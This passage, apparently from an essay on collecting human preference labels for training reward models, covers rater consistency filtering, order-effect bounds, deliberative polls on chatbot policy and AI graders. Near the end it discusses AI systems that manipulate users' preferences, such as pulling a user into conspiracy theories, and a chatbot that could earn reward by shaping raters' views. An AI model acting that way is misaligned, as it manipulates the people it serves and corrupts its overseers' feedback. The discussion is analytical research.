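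### Deleting labels or giving them less weight

In the earlier example, half the raters have a view on the pair and 80% of those choose A, while the other half toss coins, so A gets 65% of the labels. If the developer asks everyone twice and keeps only the choices that raters repeat, half of the coin-tossers repeat themselves by luck. They supply a third of the remaining labels, so A's share rises to only 70%, compared with 80% among raters who have a view. Asking a third time reduces the coin-tossers' share of the labels to a fifth and raises A's to 74%.

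With enough labels, raters' random guesses split evenly between the two answers, so removing them never changes which answer more labels favor. Removing them widens the reward gap, which stops the model from underrating the qualities that raters often guess about.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest excluding every label from raters whose consistency falls below a threshold. Any threshold can pass raters who are guessing and exclude raters who have real preferences. If raters must repeat their answers on at least 14 of 20 items, about 6% of those who guess at random will pass. About 21% of raters who repeat their answers 75% of the time in the long run will fail, although they may lean clearly towards one answer on every item.

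Weighting avoids the sharp cutoff. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the labels. The developer can multiply each rater's part of the loss by her reliability:

total loss = sum over raters of (reliability × loss on that rater's labels)

A label from a rater with a reliability of 1 then counts twice as much as one from a rater with a reliability of 0.5. But a guesser gives the same answer to a repeated two-way choice half the time, so if reliability is the repeat rate, her labels still get half the weight of a fully consistent rater's. In the example, A's share again rises only to 70%. Doubling the repeat rate and subtracting 1 gives guessers a weight of zero and brings A's share to the correct 80%.

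Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to combine a rater's results on different tests, including taking the average or the lowest score. Taking the lowest is stricter than it looks, because chance variation pulls it down. A rater who would match 75% of the time on each of three 20-item tests will have a lowest score of about 67% on average.

A developer who uses either method assumes that a rater's consistency on the repeated items is a good guide to her consistency on the rest. This assumption fails if she has firm views on most topics and none on immigration. If immigration makes up a tenth of her items, she will repeat herself about 95% of the time overall, and her guesses about immigration will keep nearly full weight. Large differences in a rater's repeat rate across topics are a sign of this problem, but measuring them takes many more repeats.

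Consistent raters may also be following a cue. Suppose 40% of raters have a view, and 70% of that group choose A. Another 30% of raters toss coins, and the remaining 30% always pick the longer answer, which is B. A gets 43% of the labels, even though most raters with a view prefer it. Removing the coin-tossers lowers A's share to 40%, so the filter has strengthened the wrong result. If an audit finds a larger bonus for length after filtering than before, the filter has favoured raters who follow that cue.

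### What the testing costs

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of testing:

| Level | What the developer does | Stated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Repeats 5–8% of each rater's items | 5–10% |
| Targeted | Repeats 5% of items and writes a second wording for 10–15% | 15–25% |
| Research-grade | Repeats 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, shows raters both wordings of 10–15%, varies the order, compares groups and interviews raters | 50% or more |

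In the example of the lightweight level, five raters each label 2,000 of the 10,000 items. Each rater also gets 100 repeats, well above the minimum of 15–20. The repeats add 500 labels, or $250, to a $5,000 budget.

Repeating 5% of the items is too little when many raters share the work, because a rater gets 15–20 repeats only by labelling 300–400 items. If 100 people labelled 100 items each, they would have five repeats apiece, which is too few to judge anyone by. Requiring at least four matches out of five would pass 19% of guessers and fail 37% of raters who repeat their answer 75% of the time. Giving each person 20 repeats would take 2,000 extra labels and cost $1,000, or 20% of the original budget.

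The budget would also grow if the developer had five raters judge each of the 10,000 items. The 50,000 labels would cost $25,000, and repeating 5% of them would cost $1,250.

For the targeted level, the cost in the worked example comes to 7–10%, well below the 15–25% in the heading. Ghafouri and colleagues keep the cost down by showing different wordings to different raters, which they say requires no extra labels. But in their example only one rater sees each item, and in only one wording. The developer could compare averages across many items to learn whether wording matters in general, but couldn't identify the particular items on which it matters, which is one purpose of this level. That would take several labels for each wording of each item.

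They also allow 2–4 hours of skilled work to write 1,000 pairs of wordings, or 7–14 seconds per pair. This seems far too little, given how hard it was to find equivalent prompts in PluriHarms. At three minutes per pair, the work would take 50 hours.

The lightweight level is still practical for a developer with a small, regular team of raters. A developer that relies on a large crowd would do better to give each person more items, or to estimate consistency for topics instead of individuals. If 100 people each repeat five items, the developer has 500 repeats, or 50 for each of ten topics. That is enough to distinguish a topic on which everyone guesses from one on which raters usually give the same answer twice.

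### Whether the model improves

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered or weighted labels, and they say it remains an open question whether doing so would help.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models predict what people want a robot to do, uses consistency weights for a different purpose. Ten participants chose among possible robot actions in 1,800 scenes, and judged 20 of the scenes twice without being told that these were repeats. Each participant's weight is the share of actions on which she made the same decision both times, and it determines how much the model's score for her counts towards its overall score.

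The weights make little difference there. For one model, the ten participants' scores average 54.4 unweighted and 54.6 weighted. This is partly because the researchers didn't correct for chance. Participants chose an average of 2.24 actions out of five, so someone choosing that many at random would match herself on about 51% of decisions. More importantly, the weights weren't used in training, so the results can't show whether weighting produces a better model.

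An older experiment did train models on cleaned labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset with the scores of eight public reward models. On about 7% of the pairs, none of the eight models scored the rater's preferred reply higher, and on another 19% only one to three did. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

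Three people re-examined 40 pairs from each level of agreement, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as additional options. Where all eight models ranked the two answers differently from the original rater, the new raters often did too, and many of the original labels looked like plain mistakes. In the harmlessness data, both answers were often bad, so the original rater had to choose arbitrarily.

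Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed every label that all eight models rejected, and deleted the harmlessness labels that only one to three models agreed with. They kept the rest, including labels where people seemed to differ in taste. They then trained one small Llama model on the cleaned data, called HH-Clean, and another on the original data. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged the HH-Clean model's answers at least as good as the other model's 77% of the time.

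This suggests that cleaning can change a model in ways that another AI model rates favorably, though GPT-4o may favor the same kinds of answers as the eight reward models, and the 77% includes ties. The researchers also report that the model trained on cleaned data predicted 83% of preferences correctly, compared with 72% for the other model. But they tested each model on its own version of the data, and labels corrected by reward models are probably easier for a model to predict.

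More fundamentally, they measured whether other models agreed with a rater, not whether she would give the same answer again. Cleaning labels this way would reverse the label of a rater with a firm but unusual preference and keep a guess that happened to match the models. It could improve a chatbot while moving it further from its raters' values.

A developer could test filtering directly by training one reward model on all the labels, another on only the labels from consistent raters, and a third on an equal number of labels chosen at random. The third is necessary because removing any large group of labels changes a model somewhat. The developer should then measure how well each model predicts new choices, including choices that the excluded raters made after more thought. Testing only on consistent raters' choices would almost guarantee that filtering looked successful.

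### Keeping choices that survive a change of order

Economists have a similar problem when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying on the choices that stay the same across presentations. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses A over B if she never chooses B when A is available. A developer could likewise record a preference for A over B only if the rater chose A in every order and wording.

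Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion never overrules a person's choices, but it doesn't rank every pair of options. A single slip is enough to leave a pair unranked. Someone who makes her usual choice 87% of the time, about as often as people did on controversial pairs in the kidney study, would have about a 57% chance of making it in all of four conditions, and only a 6% chance in all of twenty. A developer who tests many conditions might therefore need to allow occasional exceptions, which would make the criterion less simple.

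Suppose a developer shows raters a pair of answers in both orders, some time apart. A third or so, 35%, choose A both times, 15% choose B both times, and 50% choose whichever answer comes first. What the developer concludes depends on how it treats the half who follow the order:

| Treatment of raters who follow the order | A's share | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count all their labels | 60% | 0.41 |
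| Leave them out | 70% | 0.85 |
| Suppose they all prefer B | 35% | −0.62 |
| Suppose they all prefer A | 85% | 1.73 |

Each rater who follows the order gives one label to A and one to B, so A's pooled share is 60%. Of the 50 raters who choose consistently, 35 (70%) prefer A. If every rater has a preference but we don't know the preferences of those who follow the order, A's true support could be from 35% to 85%. If some of those raters have no preference, we can say only that at least 35% of the sample prefer A and at least 15% prefer B.

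Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that under plausible assumptions, researchers can identify, exactly or within a range, the preferences of people who choose the same option however it is presented. To extend the result to everyone, researchers also need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to presentation. The paper illustrates these methods with pension plans that enrol workers automatically. Someone who joins whether or not enrolment is automatic reveals a preference for joining, but someone who always accepts the default doesn't reveal what she wants.

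The developer may not need to show both orders to the same people. It could randomly show A first to half the raters and B first to the others. In the example, 15% of the first half would choose B despite seeing A first, and 35% of the second half would choose A despite seeing B first. If order only draws people towards the first answer, these are consistent raters, and again 70% of them prefer A.

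Showing some raters both orders is a useful check because it reveals how many pick the second answer both times. On average, a quarter of raters who choose at random will do this, another quarter will choose A twice, and another quarter will choose B twice. Suppose 10% of all raters pick the second answer twice, 40% pick the first answer twice, 35% choose A twice and 15% choose B twice. If the 10% who picked the second answer twice all chose at random, then about 10% of all raters probably chose A twice by luck, and another 10% chose B twice by luck. That leaves 25% who really prefer A and 5% who really prefer B, so A's share among raters with a consistent preference is about 83%, not 70%.

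To estimate everyone's preferences, the developer could check whether some groups follow the order more than others. Suppose half of 100 raters are under 40. Of the younger raters, 10 choose consistently, and 4 of those prefer A. Of the older raters, 40 choose consistently, and 31 of those prefer A. Counting the two age groups equally gives A about 59% rather than 70%. This assumes that within each age group, raters who follow the order would prefer the same answers as those who don't, and the developer can't check this from the labels.

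A developer can also work out how wrong its assumption would have to be to change the result. Here, A has majority support as long as more than 30% of the raters who follow the order would prefer A on reflection. That is a fairly weak requirement, and stating it is more useful than reporting 70% without explanation.

### Whether filtering silences people

Raters who remain after filtering may have different values from those removed. In the example, the 70% support for A was measured in only half the sample. If 80% of the excluded raters would have preferred B on reflection, A's support among all raters would be 45%, and filtering would have made a minority preference look like that of a large majority.

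Consistency may also reflect dogmatism. A rater who thinks chatbots should refuse every question about drugs will label those questions the same way each time. A rater who takes both the user's safety and the value of the information seriously may waver on difficult cases. Deleting her labels would make the model more rigid but no more faithful to people's values.

Some evidence fits this worry. The raters Ghafouri and colleagues counted as more consistent also gave harsher harm scores, and a developer who filtered by that measure of consistency could exclude raters who draw careful distinctions.

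Personal traits hardly predicted inconsistency in the same data, so filtering probably wouldn't remove many more people from one demographic group than from another. But a developer who checked only the demographic balance of the remaining raters could miss a large change in the pool's overall judgements.

The best reply is that keeping a rater's label doesn't necessarily give weight to her preferences. If she chose the first answer because it came first, counting her choice gives weight to the order of the answers. Deleting that label removes no preference of hers from the data, because either she had none or the form failed to record it.

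This reply is convincing for pure guesses but not for weak preferences. A rater who picks A 85% of the time gives the developer some information about her preference, even though she will often contradict herself when asked twice. Weighting her labels is fairer to her than deleting them, because they still count. The reply also doesn't justify presenting the remaining raters as representative of the public. A developer can reasonably drop raters who apply its own policy inconsistently, but it has much less right to remove members of a sample whose answers it promised to follow.

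A developer who reports the bounds doesn't have to exclude inconsistent raters or invent preferences for them. For each topic, the developer can publish the share of raters who consistently chose A, the share who consistently chose B, and the share who changed their answer. The distance between the bounds equals the share who changed their answer. With 100 raters, sampling error adds about nine percentage points on either side.

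The bounds assume that people who chose A every time prefer A. Changing the order of the answers reveals raters who choose by position, but not those who choose by length. If 10 of the 35 raters who chose A twice did so because it was longer, the lower bound should be 25%. A test with answers of equal length would expose the mistake.

A cautious developer could also use the bounds in training, by choosing the level of support within them that gives the smallest reward gap. Suppose 60% of raters choose A in both orders, 10% choose B in both, and 30% choose according to the order. A's support is then between 60% and 90%. Training on consistent raters alone would give a gap of 1.79, while the cautious rule gives 0.41, which still favours A. In the earlier example the bounds include 50%, so the rule gives a gap of zero.

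Caution may lead the model to miss a real but modest preference. This seems acceptable on a contested political question, but less so for safety, where a rule that favours neither answer could leave the model as likely to give a dangerous answer as a safe one.

### When the model should learn no preference

If most raters change their choice or decline to choose, and the bounds leave open which of two answers has more support, it is sensible to conclude that the labels support no preference between them. Hiring more raters of the same kind to answer the same question would only make the bounds more precise.

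Deleting the labels is a poor way to act on that conclusion, because a reward model with no labels on a topic can still inherit a preference from its base model. The developer should instead keep some of these pairs and count each as half a vote for each answer, as it might with ties. The developer has then chosen the resulting equal scores itself, and shouldn't present them as the raters' view.

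Even then, the language model would keep whatever leaning it had before reinforcement learning, so someone still has to decide what it should do.

On matters of taste, the developer can usually leave the choice to the user. A chatbot can ask a person who has just lost his job whether he wants to go through his legal rights or talk about how he feels. His answer is better evidence of what he needs than the votes of raters who don't know him. But asking before every reply would be tiresome, and users may have no settled preference either. Many may keep the developer's default, as people do with pension enrolment.

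Other decisions can't sensibly vary with each user's wishes. A chatbot needs a rule about which requests are too dangerous to answer, and a developer may want it to treat political questions the same way for everyone. In these cases the developer should write an explicit policy, explain the reasons for it and take responsibility for it. People who disagree can then challenge the policy, which is much harder when the developer attributes its own choice to raters who had no preference.

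## Helping raters form a view before they answer

A developer that needs a policy on a contested question can ask members of the public to help write it, provided it gives them the time and information to work out what they think. This takes days per person, whereas a single label takes seconds, so it works better for a few general questions, such as whether a chatbot should take sides on marriage, than for comparing thousands of pairs of answers.

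### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988, partly in response to the non-attitudes that Converse had found. He wanted to know what people would say about a subject after they had a good opportunity to consider it.

The organisers first survey a random sample of the public. They then give participants a briefing with the arguments on each side and divide them into small groups, whose moderators keep their opinions to themselves. Each group prepares questions for experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants retake the survey. As *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) explains, participants don't have to reach a shared conclusion, which removes one source of pressure to conform.

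South Korea's government used this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The undecided share of the panel fell from about 36% to about 3%. Among those who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose only slightly, from 57.0% to 59.2%, according to figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). The people who made up their minds therefore seem to have split roughly as the others had.

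*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result of a deliberative poll is hypothetical. The poll estimates what the public would think if it were better informed. A chatbot that follows the result may therefore behave in ways that most of its users, who didn't take part in the discussion, don't want.

### The Meta and Stanford forums

The largest deliberative polls about chatbots come from Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. In October 2023 they brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Over a weekend, participants discussed 38 proposals in small video groups. Software managed the speaking queue and prompted people who had said little. A control group of another 1,108 people answered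 both surveys but did not join the discussions.

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, concerned AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses in a forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). That month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed agents in a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash. The Lab also held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* in October 2025, where 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for software that makes decisions about people.

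The table shows how American participants' answers changed on five proposals. It leaves out those who placed themselves in the middle.

| Proposal | In favour | Opposed | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed (2023) | 43.7% → 34.0% | 35.7% → 51.8% | 10.4% → 3.9% |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality shouldn't answer questions outside it (2023) | 42.7% → 58.3% | 22.3% → 19.6% | 23.5% → 12.9% |
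| Chatbots should be humanlike (2023) | 39.4% → 43.4% | 38.8% → 39.0% | 9.1% → 6.1% |
| AI glasses should decide for themselves when to record (2025) | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public (2025) | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% |

A developer relying on the first survey would have concluded that Americans leaned towards letting chatbots use past conversations without telling anyone. After discussion, a majority opposed it. Only 10.4% had first said they didn't know, so some of the 16-point rise in opposition must have come from people who had already placed themselves on the scale but evidently hadn't settled their views. But participants were about as divided over whether chatbots should be humanlike after the weekend as before it.

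Some of these changes would have happened without discussion. On a scale from 0 to 10, American participants' average support for using past conversations without informing users fell by 0.97, but the control group's fell by 0.37, so the discussion can account for only the remaining 0.60. Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each country and found a statistically significant difference on 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. In total, 30 of the 144 comparisons were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance alone.

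The forum therefore changed some opinions, but on most proposals it had no detectable effect on the average. Chang and colleagues reply that an opinion which survives the counterarguments is also a considered one. This is a fair point. The average can also stay the same even though many people have formed a view, as when equal numbers move from "don't know" to each side.

The fall in "don't know" answers is harder to interpret, because someone who has spent a weekend discussing chatbots may feel that she ought to have an opinion about them. But the share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 15.6 to 20.5 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States. On questions with one right answer, correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell, which suggests that people were filling gaps in their knowledge.

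Chang and colleagues say their results generalise to each country's population, which seems too strong. The polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 members of its volunteer panels, and 9.4% of them took part. Weighting the results by age, gender and education can't correct for the absence of people who didn't care enough to come, who seem the most likely to have no view about chatbots. The control group is a better comparison, because its members had also expressed interest. Still, only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, compared with 74% of the controls, and in Germany the two groups differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before anyone had discussed them.

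A forum also gives its participants authority, in Coyne's sense, only if the developer agrees to defer to them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes public consultation as a way to understand what people expect, which makes the participants' answers evidence rather than binding decisions.

### Other ways of asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans draft principles for a chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *Let the Public Govern AI*). Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that about half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's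 own. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well on tests of language and maths.

Polis usefully lets participants pass or raise issues the developer hadn't thought of. But they get no briefing and don't discuss the issues with each other, so the method mostly collects views that people already have or form in a few seconds.

OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025 was closer to ordinary labelling. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that people largely agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which changes to make, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. Asking for reasons may have made participants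 think harder, or it may have skewed their preferences, as it seems to have done in the strawberry jam study.

In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman use a chatbot to interview participants about a hard case, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion, instead of asking which answer they prefer. The chatbot asks what someone advising her should pay attention to and summarises the reply on a card. Participants then read stories about people who moved from relying on one card to relying on another, and judge whether the change made those people wiser. Each judgement becomes an arrow between the values on the two cards, and the arrows together form a "moral graph". A value ranks high if many arrows lead to it, especially from other high-ranking values.

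This could help with missing preferences. A woman who has never wondered what a chatbot should say about abortion may know what helped her when she had to decide whether to have one. Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans and found that the values of people with such experience often ranked highest, though nobody had named them as experts. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. But a language model wrote the cards and the stories, and participants may have accepted cards that didn't describe them, as happens in choice blindness. A better check would be to show participants several cards some weeks later and see whether they pick out their own.

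In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a policy question. A language model drafted statements that the group might endorse, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the language model revised it. Participants preferred the result to a human mediator's statement 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

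The system didn't check facts or brief participants, so anything they learned came from each other's opinions. It also predicts a ranking for every member, including one who wrote two vague sentences because she had no opinion. A group may agree on a statement because its members have found common ground, or because the wording is so general that nobody objects.

### Letting a chatbot do the talking

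A weekend forum for every question would be expensive, but a chatbot could discuss the arguments with each rater cheaply. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether this has similar effects, using 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six chatbots, and a randomly assigned quarter of them discussed travel instead of the proposals.

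After about ten minutes, 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinions on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the travel group showed no such pattern. However, the deliberative polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10. Talking to a chatbot, which exposes people to arguments but not to anyone who disagrees with them, didn't narrow that gap.

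Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts don't prove that a chatbot changes minds the way a discussion does. It could be acceptable for a chatbot to explain the background to a question before people discuss it among themselves. In the AI glasses forum, 56.5% of participants used a chatbot that answered only from the briefing.

Replacing the participants with simulated ones as well has worked badly so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* built artificial citizens from the survey records of the South Korean panel and had them debate the reactors in 83 groups of six. Support for finishing the reactors, again among those taking a side, fell from 47.0% to 44.2% in one version and from 69.5% to 45.0% in another, while support in the real panel rose by two points. Debating didn't consistently bring the artificial citizens closer to the real ones than having each write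 alone did.

### Written principles and an AI grader

To apply a forum's decision to a very large number of answers, a developer can write it down as a principle and have a language model do the grading, as Anthropic did for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. For each comparison, the grader received a conversation, two answers and one of 16 principles, picked at random. The probabilities it gave the two answers became the label. If a grader gives answer A a probability of 70%, the reward model learns the same gap between the answers' scores as if 70% of raters had chosen A.

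But this percentage measures one model's confidence, not how people are divided. When Anthropic's researchers had the grader reason step by step first, its probabilities became so extreme that the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which gave better results. They therefore partly set the strength of the "preference" themselves.

This method doesn't need raters with views of their own. The people who write the principles decide what counts, in words anyone can read and criticise. If they change a principle, the developer can grade everything again in a day or so.

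Written principles can't settle everything in advance, though. A principle that favours the more balanced answer doesn't specify whether balance means equal space for each side or space in proportion to the evidence. The grader's interpretation comes from its base model and later training. Suppose two graders built on different base models apply the same principle, and one gives A a 70% chance of being the more balanced answer while the other gives it 45%. The first produces a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of A, and the second produces a gap of 0.20 in favour of B.

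Developers can test graders as they test raters, by rewording the principle, swapping the order of the answers and trying a different base model. If the grader's choice changes, the principle doesn't decide the case. It makes sense to let the grader mark such cases as undecided instead of forcing a choice. They can then go back to whoever wrote the principles. If that was a public panel, its members should also see some of the cases the grader did decide, because people who voted for "balance" may be surprised by how the grader applied it.

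### Whose view is it?

The main objection to all these methods is that the views people form are partly those of whoever designed the process. Organisers choose the briefing, the experts and the options, and even in a deliberative poll participants mostly choose among proposals that somebody else wrote. The sponsor may also have an interest in the answer. After the Meta forums, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives was higher than before in all ten national samples, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points.

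That could be because people learned what AI can do. The same participants also turned against practices that would suit a technology company, such as using people's conversations without telling them. But because an AI company paid for the event, the rise is weak evidence of what an independent event would have produced. A similar doubt applies to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), in which participants became more likely to say that the public had useful insights for guiding AI after each exercise that asked for those insights. The researchers call this basic evidence of deliberation, but it could equally be politeness.

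Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which studies AI systems that can change the preferences they are trained to satisfy. In one example, a system can draw a user into conspiracy theories that she would not have wanted to believe. The numbers below are made up to illustrate this.

Suppose the system recommends something to her ten times. Ordinary content is worth 1 point to her each time. Conspiracy content is worth −5 the first time, but she then comes to like it, and it is worth 3 each time after that.

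| Whose preferences count | Ten ordinary items | Ten conspiracy items |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | 10 | 22 |
| Hers at the start | 10 | −50 |
| Hers at the end | 10 | 30 |

A system that maximises the sum of her satisfaction at each moment will accept the bad first round for the sake of the nine good ones. Planning less far ahead would help, since conspiracy content scores higher only if the system plans for more than four rounds, but this depends on the first round being unpleasant. Judging by her original preferences protects her from the conspiracy theories, but it would also count against a system that helped her enjoy opera or give up a prejudice. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful.

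This problem is worse when a rater had no view at the start. The second row of the table is then empty, and the third contains only the view the process gave her, so we can't use either row to judge whether the process treated her well.

If the developer briefs raters with the same chatbot it is training on their later labels, the chatbot could get more reward by shaping the raters' views than by improving its answers. The developer can avoid this incentive by using a fixed chatbot for briefings and never training it on what raters later say.

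The best reply to the objection is that people always get their opinions partly from others, such as parents, newspapers and friends, and we still regard those opinions as their own. A rater who skips the briefing is influenced too, because her label may then depend on which answer is longer or how the developer worded the question. Hewitt and colleagues add that we can agree deliberation is a fair process without agreeing where it should lead, and that it mostly changes minds through reasons people recognise and accept. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of discussions on Stanford's platform, gives some support to the second claim by linking changes of opinion to well-reasoned arguments. However, this is an association, and people may find an argument well reasoned because they already lean towards it.

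The reply shows that influence can be legitimate, but a developer still needs a way to tell whether it is helping raters or steering them. One condition is that the briefing be balanced. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that outside groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for the industry-wide forum. A stronger test would be to have two teams with opposite sympathies each write a briefing they consider fair, and give each one to a random half of the participants. If 65% of one half and 45% of the other end up in favour of a proposal, whether the proposal wins a majority depends on who wrote the briefing.

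The process should also be open. The developer can publish the materials and name the sponsors, and participants should be able to add options the organisers left out. Participants also need to be able to finish without a view, because if everyone leaves with an opinion, that may only be because it was awkward not to have one.

Finally, the view should last. The Lab hopes its industry-wide forum will provide "durable steers", but the 2023 forum surveyed people only before and after the event, so we can't tell from its results whether anyone still held their new opinions a month later. The best-known long follow-up concerns America in One Room, a deliberative poll of more than 500 American voters in 2019. Fishkin and colleagues found that, about a year later, participants differed from a control group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. We can't tell from this lasting effect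 whether participants kept their views on particular policies, or whether people would keep their views on chatbots.

A developer could test whether a forum's effect on people's views lasts by surveying participants and controls again after about six weeks. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40% to 60% among participants during the forum but stays at 40% among controls, and six weeks later the figures are 57% and 42%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 15, so about three-quarters of the effect has lasted. The developer should also check that the same people still hold the view.

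Persistence is not enough on its own, because the effects of steering can last too. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome that, but a chatbot arguing for the theory might have had an equally lasting effect. The balance and openness of the conversation would distinguish helping people form a view from steering them.

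Even a well-formed view can go out of date. At the start of the 2023 forum, 49.8% of American participants said that AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38.2% in the sample recruited two years later. A developer that trains on a public panel's judgement should therefore record when it collected that judgement and expect to ask again.
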